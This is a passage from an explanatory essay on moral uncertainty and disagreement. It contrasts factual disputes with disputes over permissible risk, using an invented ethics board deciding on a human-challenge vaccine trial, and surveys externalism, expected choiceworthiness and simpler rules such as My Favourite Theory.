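# How to decide when people disagree about the facts and about what is morally permissible

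## Disputes over facts and disputes over what is permissible

People who must reach a decision together can have a *factual dispute*, a disagreement about how the world is or what a proposed act would bring about. They can also have a *boundary dispute*, a disagreement about which acts are morally permissible. A boundary dispute can remain after everyone has accepted the same facts.

Philosophers of moral uncertainty ask what a person should do when unsure which moral principles are correct. Social choice theorists study, often mathematically, how to combine many people's judgements into one. Political philosophers ask when a state may impose a rule on people who reject it. All three groups face the question of whether a *decision procedure* (a method for reaching a choice) should treat disputes over facts the same way as disputes over what is permissible.

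### A board that must approve a trial

In an invented case, the three members of an ethics board, Ana, Ben and Chloe, must decide whether to allow a vaccine trial in which researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers with a virus. Each member has an estimate of the risk that a volunteer will be seriously injured. Each also has a limit, the highest risk they think the researchers may impose on a volunteer.

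| Member | Estimated risk | Highest acceptable risk | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.1% | 0.2% | Allow |
| Ben | 1% | 2% | Allow |
| Chloe | 1% | 0.2% | Refuse |

Ana and Chloe have the same limit and differ only on a fact. Chloe would allow the trial if she accepted Ana's estimate, and Ana would refuse it if she accepted Chloe's. Evidence could change either of their minds. Suppose a similar trial with 100 volunteers ended without a serious injury. The chance of that result was about 90% on Ana's estimate and about 37% on Chloe's, so the result would favour Ana's estimate by a factor of about two and a half. Three such results would favour it by a factor of about fifteen.

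Those trials would not settle Ben and Chloe's disagreement, which is only about how much risk is permissible. Both put the risk at 1%, but Ben thinks researchers may expose a consenting adult to a risk of that size, and Chloe thinks they may not.

Ana and Ben disagree about both the risk and the limit, but both would allow the trial, Ana because she thinks it fairly safe and Ben because he tolerates more danger. Discussion might end their agreement, since Ana would oppose the trial if Ben persuaded her that the risk was 1%, and Ben would oppose it if she persuaded him that the limit was 0.2%. They would also disagree about a different trial whose risk they both put at 1%. Two of the three members would allow the present trial, but whether counting verdicts is the right way to combine their judgements is a separate problem.

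A person's *permissible set* contains the options that, in that person's view, one may choose without doing wrong. Moral views and groups can have permissible sets too. If nobody on the board thinks there is a duty to allow the trial, then Ana's set and Ben's set each contain both allowing the trial and refusing it, while Chloe's contains only refusing it. The set depends on both the estimate and the limit, so a verdict alone does not show what kind of dispute lies behind it. Some philosophers use "permissible" more strictly. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, mostly count an option as permissible only if no available option is more *choiceworthy*, meaning that there are no stronger reasons to choose something else. Ana could think the trial the better option and still think refusal permissible in the wider sense, but not in this stricter one.

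### The same disputes outside the example

Real boards review trials of this kind, and both disputes appear in the literature on them. *Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)* (Nord-Bronzyk, Young and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 276 such trials between 1980 and 2021. Among more than 15,000 participants, the reviewers found 24 serious adverse events (less than 0.2%) and no deaths or permanent damage. This record is reassuring, but most of it concerns familiar infections, and it provides little evidence about the risks of a new one.

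During the COVID-19 pandemic, people disagreed about how risky it would be to infect volunteers for research. This was a factual dispute, even if nobody could resolve it in time. In *SARS-CoV-2 challenge studies*, Bull, Jamrozik and colleagues (2020) warned that anyone assessing the risk would be working with changing and sometimes contested epidemiology. Early on, some writers objected to trials with an estimated risk of death of 0.03%. In 2021, the charity 1 Day Sooner put the figure for healthy participants at about 0.01%. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues explain that part of the difficulty is that such estimates usually start from the expected death rate among infected people in a population resembling the volunteers, whereas a trial adds safeguards, such as close monitoring, that reduce the risk.

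The limits vary at least as much as the estimates. The bioethicist David Resnik proposes that no participant should face more than a 1% chance of serious harm such as death or permanent disability, which would rule out Ben's limit of 2%. Other writers want no fixed limit, provided that the benefits justify the risk. One such proposal, offered mainly to start discussion, would allow a trial with a 10% risk of death if the expected benefit to the population were 100,000 times the expected harm to participants.

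Agreeing on the statistics does not settle what risk is permissible. Resnik's 1% is close to an American's 1 in 95 lifetime chance of dying in a car crash, while the risk from an ordinary car ride is at most about 1 in 300,000. Someone who accepts both figures must still decide which, if either, is a fair comparison for a trial that a volunteer joins once.

### An older version of the distinction

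The American philosopher Charles Leslie Stevenson (1908–1979) drew a similar line between disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude. In one of his examples, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, a mother does not want her son to play football because it is dangerous. The son agrees that it is dangerous but wants to play anyway. Stevenson thought most moral arguments involve both kinds of disagreement. A union and a company arguing over wages may disagree about the cost of living and the company's profits, but they also want different things. The ethical issue would end if their attitudes came to agree, even if they still disagreed about some facts, but agreeing on all the facts would not end it if they still wanted different things. By that test, Ana and Ben have no ethical disagreement about this particular trial, although their principles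 conflict.

Stevenson also held that moral judgements consist at least partly in attitudes of favour and disfavour, but one can distinguish factual disputes from boundary disputes without accepting that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), moral realists, who think that there are objective moral truths, treat a moral disagreement as a conflict of beliefs that cannot all be true. On their account, Ben or Chloe, or both, must have the wrong limit. Whether people can be wrong about a boundary affects how a group should respond to a boundary dispute, but the dispute exists either way.

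A boundary dispute doesn't have to be permanent either. Philosophers call a moral disagreement *radical* if it would persist even in the best conditions for inquiry that people could hope to reach. Many everyday moral disagreements are not radical. People often disagree about the death penalty, for instance, because they disagree about its effects. Ben and Chloe's dispute does not depend on a factual disagreement, but it might still end if one of them thought harder about what consent can justify. How much actual moral disagreement is radical remains an open empirical question.

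### Acting well without knowing the facts

The right decision given all the facts can differ from the right decision given the available evidence. Suppose no volunteer in the trial would be harmed. In one sense, the board would then do nothing wrong by allowing it. But no member knows this, and few people would praise a board for approving a trial it had every reason to think reckless.

The standard illustration is a case the philosopher Frank Jackson published in 1991. A doctor, Jill, has three drugs for a patient with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint but not cure it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure the patient completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which.

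Given all the facts, Jill ought to prescribe whichever of B and C is the cure. Philosophers call this the *fact-relative* or objective sense of "ought". But she cannot act on that advice, and in the *evidence-relative* sense she ought to prescribe A. The *belief-relative* sense depends on her *credences*, her degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. The belief-relative and evidence-relative answers differ when someone misjudges the evidence. For example, if the published data clearly supported Ana's estimate of 0.1%, Chloe's refusal would fit her own credences but not the evidence.

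Expected utility theory is the usual way to make the reasoning about the drugs exact. Each possible outcome receives a number, its utility, which is higher the more reason there is to bring the outcome about. To find the expected utility of an option, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, the complete cure has a utility of 100, the partial cure 90 and the patient's death −100. With B and C equally likely to be the cure:

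- Expected utility of A = 90
- Expected utility of B = (0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × −100) = 0
- Expected utility of C = (0.5 × −100) + (0.5 × 100) = 0

So Jill should prescribe A. When the numbers measure how good the outcomes are, the same sum gives the option's *expected value*.

The case is also a counterexample to the rule of doing whatever is most likely to be right in the fact-relative sense. Drug A has no chance of being the best drug, while B and C each have an even chance, so if Jill followed the rule she would choose B or C and risk her patient's life. The size of the possible loss matters as well as its probability. With these utilities, Jill would do better with B than with A only if she were more than 95% sure that B was the cure.

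This does not require the view that only consequences matter, because utility can stand for the strength of the reasons in favour of an outcome, including reasons about who did what to whom. But the board members' limits do not work like an expected-value sum. Chloe's limit stays at 0.2% however many lives the vaccine might save, so it resembles what philosophers call a *constraint*, a moral rule against a type of act that holds even when breaking it would do more good.

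### The standard and the procedure

An expected-utility sum can serve as a standard of rightness, which settles what makes a choice right, or as a decision procedure, which people follow in order to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consequentialism, the view that the rightness of acts depends on their consequences, illustrates the difference with golf. The laws of physics govern the ball's flight, but a golfer need not calculate forces before a shot. Likewise, an investor may judge investments by their total return and still do best by buying an index fund instead of trying to pick winners. Jeremy Bentham, who proposed to measure acts by the pleasure and pain they produce, did not expect people to do this calculation before every moral judgement.

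A standard is useful even when nobody applies it directly, because people can use it to choose and improve procedures. A group can also share a procedure without sharing a standard. For example, Ben and Chloe might both accept a majority vote even though each believes the other votes on a mistaken principle.

The distinction also makes the board's figures harder to interpret. Chloe may believe that exposing anyone to a risk above 0.2% wrongs that person, in which case 0.2% is part of her standard. Or she may have adopted the figure as a working rule, because she has seen researchers understate risks and wants a margin for error. Then her disagreement with Ben is partly factual after all, since it depends on how far one can trust such estimates. One can ask of any precise figure why it should not be a little higher or lower, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decisions under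 uncertainty raises this worry about limits of 0.1% and 0.2%. The worry is less pressing for a working rule, which has to set the limit somewhere.

### Doubt in one person and disagreement between several

So far each board member has been sure of a limit, but a person can also be unsure what the limit is. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Alice, who has £20 and could spend it on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows what the money would do in either case, but she doesn't know how much she owes to distant strangers, and so whether the meal is permissible. Alice faces *moral uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about which *moral view* is correct. A moral view can be a whole theory, such as utilitarianism, or a single principle by which some options count as permissible or better than others, such as "No volunteer may face a risk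 above 0.2%."

Moral uncertainty and moral disagreement can each occur without the other. Three board members who were each evenly torn between limits of 0.2% and 2% would be uncertain but have nothing to argue about. Ben and Chloe would still disagree if each were certain. Stevenson tried to unify the two by treating a person's uncertainty as a disagreement with herself, though he later regretted saying so little about private deliberation.

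Disagreement can still produce uncertainty. Chloe may notice that Ben is as intelligent and well read as she is and has thought about research ethics for as long. He may know arguments or have had experiences that would change her mind. One of them may also have made a mistake, and she has no special reason to assume that the mistake is his. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that such disagreement should lower a person's confidence in her favoured view, but they leave open by how much. If Chloe ends up with a credence of 70% in her own limit and 30% in Ben's, she is herself uncertain about part of what the board disputes.

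A group that disagrees cannot necessarily decide the way one uncertain person would. Barrett and Schmidt (2024), in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, observe that theories of moral uncertainty address how an individual should act on her own credences, and that it is unclear whose credences should count when a government acts. The board has the same problem, because the 70% is Chloe's own credence and Ben has no obligation to decide by it.

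### Five positions

There are five competing positions on how to treat the two kinds of dispute. The first two mainly concern individuals in doubt, the last two mainly concern groups, and the third applies to both.

1. Only uncertainty about the facts should change what a person ought to do; the true moral principles apply whatever she believes about them, as Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, argues.
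2. A person should weigh moral views by their probability, as she weighs factual possibilities, and choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness, which is the approach that MacAskill and colleagues favour wherever the views allow such a sum.
3. Rival moral views should bargain or vote over the options, as if each had a representative at the table, which avoids the need to measure their claims on a common scale.
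4. A group should pool its members' probabilities and their values separately, and derive its choice from the two results instead of from the members' verdicts.
5. A government may enforce a rule only if it can justify the rule to every reasonable person, a requirement that Barrett and Schmidt call the public justification principle.

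## The view that only disagreement about facts should change what one does

The first of the five positions is that only uncertainty about the facts, not uncertainty about morality, should change what a person ought to do. Philosophers often call this view *externalism*, because it places the standards for judging an act outside the agent's own moral opinions.

Harman supports this view with two cases that have the same odds, one involving doubt about facts and the other doubt about morality. Barbara, a police officer with poor aim, has promised to practise at a shooting range. She is 90% sure that the range is empty, but thinks there is a 10% chance that a cleaner is behind the targets. She clearly should not shoot. Bob has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he taught her twin brother. He is 90% sure that he ought to do it, but after listening to speeches about the place of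 women in society, he now thinks there is a 10% chance that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong. The speeches have not changed any of his factual beliefs. If moral risks worked like factual ones, Bob should break his promise, provided that the possible wrong was grave enough. Harman thinks he should teach Sue, and that Sue could reasonably resent a refusal even if she knew his reason.

Other cases seem to show that moral doubt is a reason for caution. Bernard, a slaveholder in the early 1800s, is 90% sure that he has a duty to beat slaves who disobey, but abolitionist speeches have left him 10% sure that this is deeply wrong. He should not beat them. According to Harman, this is because he knows he would be beating captive people, and beating them is in fact wrong. He would therefore have had the same reason to stop even if the speeches had given him no doubts.

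Harman does give moral beliefs one role, as evidence about facts. Suppose an adviser with sound moral views tells Betsy that pressing a button is probably a minor duty but may be a grave wrong. Betsy should then suspect that the button might injure someone, so she should not press it, for the same reason that Barbara should not shoot.

### Whether a false moral view excuses wrongdoing

Harman's main argument concerns blame. It starts from Anne, who gives her dying husband what she has every reason to think is a cure. It is poison, but Anne is not to blame for poisoning him, because she did what she ought to have done given her beliefs. The argument then runs as follows:

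1. A person is to blame for an act only if, given her beliefs, she ought not to have done it.
2. If moral beliefs helped to settle what she ought to do in this sense, anyone certain of a false moral view ought to act as that view requires.
3. Such a person would then be blameless, as Anne is.
4. But some people who act on false moral views with complete conviction are to blame.
5. So moral beliefs do not help to settle what a person ought to do.

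For the fourth step, Harman describes Max, who works for a Mafia family and sincerely believes that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people when the family's finances are at stake. Harman admits that this step is controversial. One objection is that Max is ignorant, just as Anne is. But Anne did not know she was poisoning anyone, whereas Max knows he is killing innocent people, and Harman thinks this knowledge is enough to make him blameworthy. Another objection is that Max is to blame only for thinking too little about morality. Harman answers that ethics is hard, and that Max may have thought about it as much as most people do, listened to the objections, and concluded that his critics had fallen for a feeble morality.

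Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, argues that moral doubt is relevant but that Max's confidence does not excuse him. He replaces the agent's credences with what he calls epistemic probabilities. Someone who says "There's a 10% chance that a cleaner is back there" is talking about the range rather than her own mind, and she can be wrong. Sepielli treats moral claims the same way. Bob may be 10% sure that it is wrong for women to drive, but Sepielli thinks the chance of this is about zero, so Bob has no moral risk to avoid.

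This deals with the case of Bob and Max, but it helps less when people dispute the right answer. Sepielli acknowledges that he is expressing his own credences when he puts the chance at zero. On the ethics board, Ben and Chloe could assign very different chances to the claim that a 2% risk is permissible, and each could think the other mistaken. Their dispute about the boundary would then become a dispute about probabilities.

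Sepielli also questions whether only blame matters here. A person who wants to do right but does not know what is right needs a way to make her best attempt. "Act on whichever moral view is true" does not help her, because she doesn't know which one that is. Harman accepts that Bob should refuse to teach Sue in one sense, which is that his moral credences favor refusing. But she finds this no more interesting than what someone should believe about the age of the earth if she ignored the scientists and listened only to a man who puts it at 6,000 years. She adds the case of Mary, who mistakes a bad way of reasoning for a good one. Mary's opinion does not make the reasoning good, and Mary should not believe its conclusions.

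Sepielli agrees about Mary's reasoning, but thinks something would also have gone wrong if she had rejected a conclusion she took her evidence to support. He therefore accepts two standards. One depends on the true moral view and the probabilities of the facts, the other on the probabilities of the moral views, and no third standard combines them. If he is right, externalism describes one of two senses of "ought", and people in moral doubt still need the other.

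### Whether moral caution is a fetish

A second argument concerns the motives of people who act on moral doubt. Weatherson (2014), in *Running risks morally*, denies that there is such a wrong as moral recklessness. He compares Carla, who is baking with a powder that is probably sweetener but may be arsenic, with Martha, who would like a steak and thinks that eating meat is probably permissible but may be seriously wrong. Carla should leave the powder out. But Weatherson thinks that if eating meat is in fact permissible, Martha does nothing wrong by ordering the steak.

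Weatherson asks what could move Martha to give up eating meat. She does not value the cow's interests above her dinner and, if eating meat is permissible, she does not have to. Her motive would therefore have to be a wish to avoid wrongdoing, whatever wrongdoing turns out to be. Philosophers call this concern for morality *de dicto*, as opposed to *de re* concern for the things that actually make acts right or wrong. Weatherson argues that good people mostly have *de re* concern. Someone who dives into a river after a drowning child should be thinking of the child, not of the rightness of rescuing children. He follows the philosopher Michael Smith in calling the bare concern for rightness a *fetish*.

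Weatherson finds the same fault in excessive concern for one's own welfare as such. Suppose a man is confident that stopping at an art gallery would do him no particular good, but thinks there is a slight chance that appreciating art is part of a good life. Weatherson thinks this slight doubt gives the man no reason to stop, and concludes that Martha's doubt gives her no reason to change her order either.

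*Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation* (Sepielli, 2016) disputes the account of Martha's motives. People often act for the sake of things they are unsure about, as when they drive to a shop that may be closed. If Martha is half convinced that animal suffering matters, the suffering itself can move her, though less strongly than if she were certain. Similarly, Ben could oppose the vaccine trial out of concern for the volunteers, even if he only suspected that a 1% risk would wrong them.

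Even if Martha cared about rightness as such, that might not be a vice. Smith criticized people who have no other motive, and Martha could care directly about people and animals whenever she was sure what she owed them. Sepielli also doubts that a bad motive could show a moral rule to be false. A person in doubt has to do something, and ignoring the doubt hardly seems better motivated than acting cautiously.

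Hicks's reply, in *Moral Hedging and Responding to Reasons*, concedes more to the critics. By "moral hedging" she means choosing what seems morally safer because of moral doubt, as someone might adopt a vegan diet without being sure that eating animals is wrong. She grants the principle that seems to condemn Martha, that an act has moral worth only when the agent responds properly to moral reasons. But she argues that people in non-ideal conditions have moral reasons of their own, and that some concern for doing right as such is a proper response to them. Her argument shows that a cautious act can deserve praise, but not how often caution is required. Together, these replies make the charge of fetishism hard to sustain as a general objection.

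### Whether moral risks can be compared

Podgorski reports in *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem* that Brian Hedden considers only one rule for moral doubt to be a serious candidate. The rule is to multiply an act's expected value on each moral view by one's credence in that view and add up the results. In *Does MITE Make Right?* (2016), Hedden argues that this sum requires comparing the size of a wrong on one view with the size of a wrong on another, and that nobody has found a consistent, non-arbitrary way to do this.

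In an example Harman mentions, someone could push one person in front of a train to save five others. A utilitarian, who wants to produce the most well-being overall, thinks pushing is required, and a Kantian thinks it is forbidden. A person torn between the two views can weigh them against each other only if she knows whether letting the five die is as bad on the utilitarian view as killing the one is on the Kantian view, and neither view contains that information.

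In *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, Sepielli recalls one proposed solution, which was to find acts that both views rank alike and use them as a common measure. Hedden and the philosopher Toby Ord objected that two views can agree on the order of three acts, and on how the gap between the first two compares with the gap between the last two, but differ on the size of every gap. Similarly, two maps can show distances in the same proportions but have different scales.

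Moral doubt could still be relevant even if every attempt at comparison failed. A person could act on the moral view she thinks most likely, which requires no comparison of stakes but still depends on her moral credences. Hedden's argument therefore counts against one way of accounting for moral doubt, and externalists need Harman's or Weatherson's argument to rule out the others.

### When moral and factual beliefs are connected

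Podgorski's objection to externalism relies on the fact that a moral belief can be evidence about the world. An angel, who knows what is good and never lies, gives Heloise a box and promises that something very good will happen if she opens it. She can tell from the noise inside that it holds either an azzip or a buzzip, two imaginary creatures. She is evenly split between two theories of value. On theory A, releasing an azzip is good (+1) and releasing a buzzip is very bad (−2). On theory B, the values are reversed. In a second case, the box comes from an equally truthful devil, who promises that something very bad will happen if she opens it.

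| If this theory is true | Heloise's credence | Angel's box holds | Value of opening | Devil's box holds | Value of opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Azzip | +1 | Buzzip | −2 |
| B | 50% | Buzzip | +1 | Azzip | −2 |

Heloise should open the angel's box and leave the devil's alone. But suppose theory A is true, and an externalist works out the expected value from Heloise's credences about the creature and the values in theory A:

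- Opening either box = (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × −2) = −0.5
- Leaving it closed = 0

By this sum she should leave the angel's box closed, although she is certain that opening it would be morally better. Changing the numbers would not help, because her credences about the creature are the same in both cases, and a rule that uses only those credences must give the same answer for both boxes.

The usual sum over moral views also fails if it treats the creature and the theory as unconnected, because each theory then gives both boxes −0.5. Podgorski fixes this by asking, for each theory, what the box would contain if that theory were true. The angel's box then scores (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 1) = 1, and the devil's scores −2. But the corrected sum still uses Heloise's moral credences, which externalists want to leave out.

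Externalists could accept the odd result and insist that Heloise should think about the creatures and not about goodness. They often cite Huckleberry Finn, who believes he has a duty to return his friend Jim to slavery but does not do so, out of compassion. Podgorski replies that Huck's case shows at most that moral beliefs should not be a person's only guide. Heloise would have to ignore hers entirely, and in a variant of the case she would have to ignore her certainty that one of her options was cruel or unfair.

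Robinson, in *Is Normative Uncertainty Irrelevant If Your Descriptive Uncertainty Depends on It?*, offers the externalist a better defence. The calculation went wrong because it left out two facts that Heloise knows, namely what the angel said and that the angel is truthful. Robinson describes a similar mistake in a case with no moral doubt, where a friend who is kind nine times out of ten offers someone a pie. The pie is either delicious (+1) or full of exploding ink (−2), and its name gives no clue. Anyone who considered only the name would calculate an expected value of −0.5 and refuse the pie. Including the friend's habits raises the expected value to (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × −2) = 0.7.

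Robinson also constructs harder cases. In one, someone has an urgent message for Zoe, who spends her Saturdays on whatever cause she judges worthiest and is usually right. If relieving poverty matters most, she is probably at a homeless shelter. If personal relationships matter most, she is probably helping her new neighbours move in. The messenger doubts where to find her because he doubts which cause matters most, so an externalist who takes account of the first doubt seems to take account of the second as well. Harman's exception for moral beliefs that serve as evidence would cover this case. Robinson concludes that externalists can escape the objection in general, but only if they give a more careful account of when a doubt is relevant and stop classifying doubts as moral or factual simply by the kind of fact the doubt is about.

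### What a divided board could do with the advice

Harman and Weatherson write about individuals, but their view has consequences for the ethics board. Ana and Chloe, who disagree only about the risk of the trial, should pool their evidence and revise their estimates. Ben and Chloe, who agree that the risk is 1%, have no comparable evidence to pool. If the correct limit is 0.2%, Chloe has no reason to yield and Ben ought to join her, whatever he believes. If it is 2%, Chloe has no moral ground for refusing. Ben's intelligence and sincerity may make Chloe less confident, but they do not change what she ought to do. The two of them also cannot settle on a limit of 1% merely because each might be mistaken, since the trial would still wrong the volunteers if the true limit is 0.2%.

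This works badly as a procedure. Ben and Chloe each believe they have the correct limit, so each would take the advice as a reason to stand firm, and one of them would be misapplying it without knowing. Max would stand firm too. Harman's verdicts on Bob and Bernard are persuasive partly because her readers already know who is right about women and slavery, but nobody on the board can show who is right about the 2%.

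An externalist can reply that the view is a standard of rightness, not a procedure for making decisions. Robinson notes that, for externalists, a person in moral doubt may be unable to know what she ought to do, even in the sense of "ought" that allows for her limited evidence. The board would then need some other way to decide, and externalism does not rule one out. If the members have promised to abide by a majority vote, the promise is a fact, and true morality may require them to keep it. Chloe could then accept losing the vote because she gave her word, without treating the chance that Ben is right as a reason. But she might believe that no promise between board members can make it permissible to endanger a volunteer. If Ben disagreed, the vote would become a second boundary dispute, and under externalism the answer would again depend on which of them was right.

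## The view that moral claims should be weighed by probability, as facts are

Externalism gives Ben and Chloe no way to act on their doubts about the correct limit. The second of the five positions gives them one by weighing moral views with the same kind of calculation that settled Jill's choice of drug. A person scores each option according to each moral view, multiplies each score by her credence in that view, and adds up the results for each option. She then chooses the option with the highest total, which is called its *expected choiceworthiness*.

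Suppose someone is 60% sure that an act is slightly good (+1) and 40% sure that it is gravely wrong (−10). Abstaining scores 0 either way.

- Expected choiceworthiness of acting = (0.6 × 1) + (0.4 × −10) = −3.4
- Expected choiceworthiness of abstaining = 0

She should abstain, even though she thinks the act is probably good. With these scores, she should go ahead only if she is at least about 91% sure that it is good.

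The rule sometimes favours an option that is not the best on any moral view. In *Normative Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2014) gives a moral counterpart to Jill's case. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of medicine for a man and two chimpanzees with the same illness. The whole vial would cure either the man or both chimpanzees. If she splits it, the man would be at 99% of full health and the chimpanzees at 50%. She thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare has no moral value and that it has the same value as a human's.

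| Option | Chimpanzees do not count (50%) | Chimpanzees count equally (50%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cure the man | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Split the medicine | 99 | 199 | 149 |
| Cure the chimpanzees | 0 | 200 | 100 |

Splitting the medicine is one point short of the best option on either view, but it has the highest total, so Susan should hedge.

### Facts and moral views in one sum

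The same calculation can include doubts about the facts. Suppose Chloe is now evenly split between Ana's estimate of the injury rate (0.1%) and her own (1%). As before, she has 70% credence in her own limit (0.2%) and 30% in Ben's (2%). Allowing the trial scores +1 if the injury rate is within the correct limit and −10 if the rate exceeds that limit. Refusing scores 0.

| Injury rate | Correct limit | Chloe's credence | Score for allowing |
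|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 35% | +1 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 15% | +1 |
| 1% | 0.2% | 35% | −10 |
| 1% | 2% | 15% | +1 |

The total for allowing is (0.65 × 1) + (0.35 × −10) = −2.85, so Chloe should refuse. Three similar trials of 100 volunteers without a serious injury would reduce her credence in the 1% rate from 50% to about 6%. The total would then be about +0.5, and she should allow the trial without having changed her mind about the limit. A good moral argument could have the same effect. If it reduced her credence in the 0.2% limit to below about 18%, she should allow the trial without any new evidence about its safety. (The table multiplies her two credences together, which is correct only if the doubts are unconnected, as Heloise's were not.)

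MacAskill and colleagues tentatively favour a single sum of this kind. Its drawback is that some moral views include their own rule for factual risks, such as always choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and the sum replaces that rule with an average. MacAskill and colleagues defend this by treating attitudes to risk as a matter of rationality rather than morality, and they accept that their method ignores doubts about rationality.

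The drawback matters to the board because a limit on risk is a view about how to respond to risk. The table preserves Chloe's limit only by counting a breach of it as bad in itself. If the scores covered only injuries and lives saved, her limit would not affect the calculation, and a large enough benefit could justify any risk.

### Reasons to treat the two doubts alike

In *Rationality and Moral Risk*, Tarsney (2017) starts from the idea that what it is rational for someone to do depends on her own beliefs about the value of her options. If so, her moral doubts matter for the same reason as her factual doubts.

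MacAskill and colleagues argue that it would be arbitrary to give moral claims their own theory of decision, since nobody thinks that biological claims, for instance, need one. It makes sense to assign probabilities to moral claims even if moral truths, unlike the outcome of a trial, could not have been otherwise. Mathematical truths could not have been otherwise either, yet someone who has not worked out the thousandth decimal digit of π can reasonably give a 10% credence to its being a 7, and pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is.

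MacAskill and colleagues also describe Sophie, who is certain that she ought not to eat any animal that is a person, but doubts whether chickens are persons. She cannot tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different responses, she might have to work hard to classify her doubt before ordering dinner, which they find bizarre. An externalist could accept this result, since externalists already accept that people in moral doubt may be unable to know what they ought to do. But the example shows that a procedure that treats the two kinds of doubt differently would be hard to use.

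### Two simpler rules

Some philosophers take moral doubt seriously but reject adding up an option's value under each moral view, weighted by that view's probability. Under *My Favourite Theory*, a person follows the moral view she thinks is most likely to be true. Under *My Favourite Option*, she chooses the option that is most likely to be permissible, counting every view she finds at all credible. The main attraction of both rules is that she doesn't have to compare stakes across views.

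It is also their main weakness. In the first example above, both rules lead the person to act, because a 60% chance of doing something slightly good takes priority over a 40% chance of doing a grave wrong, no matter how grave the wrong would be. Susan could never split the medicine under either rule, since splitting is not the best option on either view.

Another problem with My Favourite Theory is that its results depend on how one counts moral views. Barrett and Schmidt imagine someone with 60% credence in consequentialism, 30% in Kantianism and 10% in virtue ethics, which judges acts by the character they express. Consequentialism is her favourite. But if she divides it into three versions and gives each 20%, Kantianism becomes her favourite, although her credence in it is still 30%. Expected choiceworthiness does not have this problem, because three views with 20% each contribute as much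 to the total as one view with 60% when the scores are the same.

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended My Favourite Theory in 2014, proposed counting two views as versions of one theory only if the person is certain that they will never require different things of her. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this leaves most people with very little credence in any one theory. Their example is Tracy, who has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 98% in prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. She is unsure how much extra weight, so she divides the 98% equally among 98 versions. Utilitarianism is then her favourite theory, so she must follow it even where all 98 versions of prioritarianism forbid what it requires.

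Gustafsson has since abandoned the rule for another reason. The rule can lead someone to make a series of choices that is worse in expectation, on every moral view she finds credible, than another series she could have chosen (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, entry on decisions under uncertainty).

My Favourite Option gives the same answer however one divides consequentialism into versions, provided that all the versions favour the same act. But its answer can change depending on how one divides up the options. It can also favour one option over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first.

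### Comparing the stakes

Anyone who rejects the simpler rules needs an answer to Hedden's objection about comparing stakes. One of his examples uses two closely related views: total utilitarianism, which aims for the most well-being overall, and average utilitarianism, which aims for the highest average. Suppose a policy would increase the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average happiness. If a unit of average well-being counts the same as a unit of total well-being, a person should adopt the policy unless she is more than 99.9999999916% sure of the average view. With a different exchange rate between the units, the same problem arises for populations of another size.

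MacAskill and colleagues reply that some comparisons are hard, or perhaps impossible, but that others are easy. It makes sense to say that James thinks extramarital sex is a minor wrong while Jane thinks it is an abomination. Two forms of utilitarianism that differ only in whether animals count can also be compared, because it is natural to assume that a human life is worth the same on both. If 100 human lives are worth 100 on each view, and an animal's life is worth half a human's on the view that counts animals, then adding 800 animals raises the total to 500 on that view and leaves it at 100 on the other.

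Chloe's comparison is of this easier kind. The two limits she is considering can belong to moral views that are otherwise identical, so the vaccine's benefits can have the same score on both. The rule doesn't determine how bad it would be to exceed the 0.2% limit if that limit is correct. Chloe still has to judge that herself, and the −10 in her table represents her judgement.

When moral views have less in common, philosophers have tried other ways to compare them. MacAskill and colleagues suggest a single scale of choiceworthiness, on which rival views place acts at different points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry questions whether rival views share such a scale. If two views differed only in the size of all their stakes, it is hard to see what could be evidence for one over the other. Tarsney proposes basing comparisons on the content of the views, including the deeper claims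 meant to justify them, instead of imposing a formula from outside.

Ted Lockhart, whose 2000 book revived interest in moral uncertainty, proposed one such formula. It stretches or shrinks each view's scores until the gap between its best and worst options is the same for every view. This stops any view from dominating just because its numbers are large, but it distorts the easy cases. In the example with animals, the 100 human lives would be worth 100 on the view that ignores animals but only 20 on the view that counts them.

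MacAskill and colleagues therefore use a formula only as a fallback, for views that one really cannot compare. Their formula gives each view's scores the same variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread around their average. They tentatively calculate the variance over the options available at the time, so withdrawing one option can change which of the others a person should choose.

### Views that do not come with numbers

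The sum also requires each moral view to imply how much better one option is than another. Some views imply this by how they rank gambles. If a view holds that saving one life for certain is exactly as choiceworthy as a 50% chance of saving two, then on that view, saving one person rather than nobody is as big an improvement as saving two rather than one.

Other views only rank acts. MacAskill and colleagues read Kant as holding that murder is worse than lying and that lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but they think it makes no sense to ask which gap is larger. Still other views only sort acts into the permitted and the forbidden, so they cannot classify an act as permissible but not best.

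This is a serious difficulty for boundary disputes, because many of them are between views of this kind. If Chloe thinks only that a risk above 0.2% is forbidden, her view does not imply a score of −10 or any other number. She could invent one, but the result would then depend on a figure that is not part of her view. MacAskill and colleagues handle such views with methods borrowed from voting, and add up scores only where the moral views allow it.

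### Unlikely views with extreme stakes

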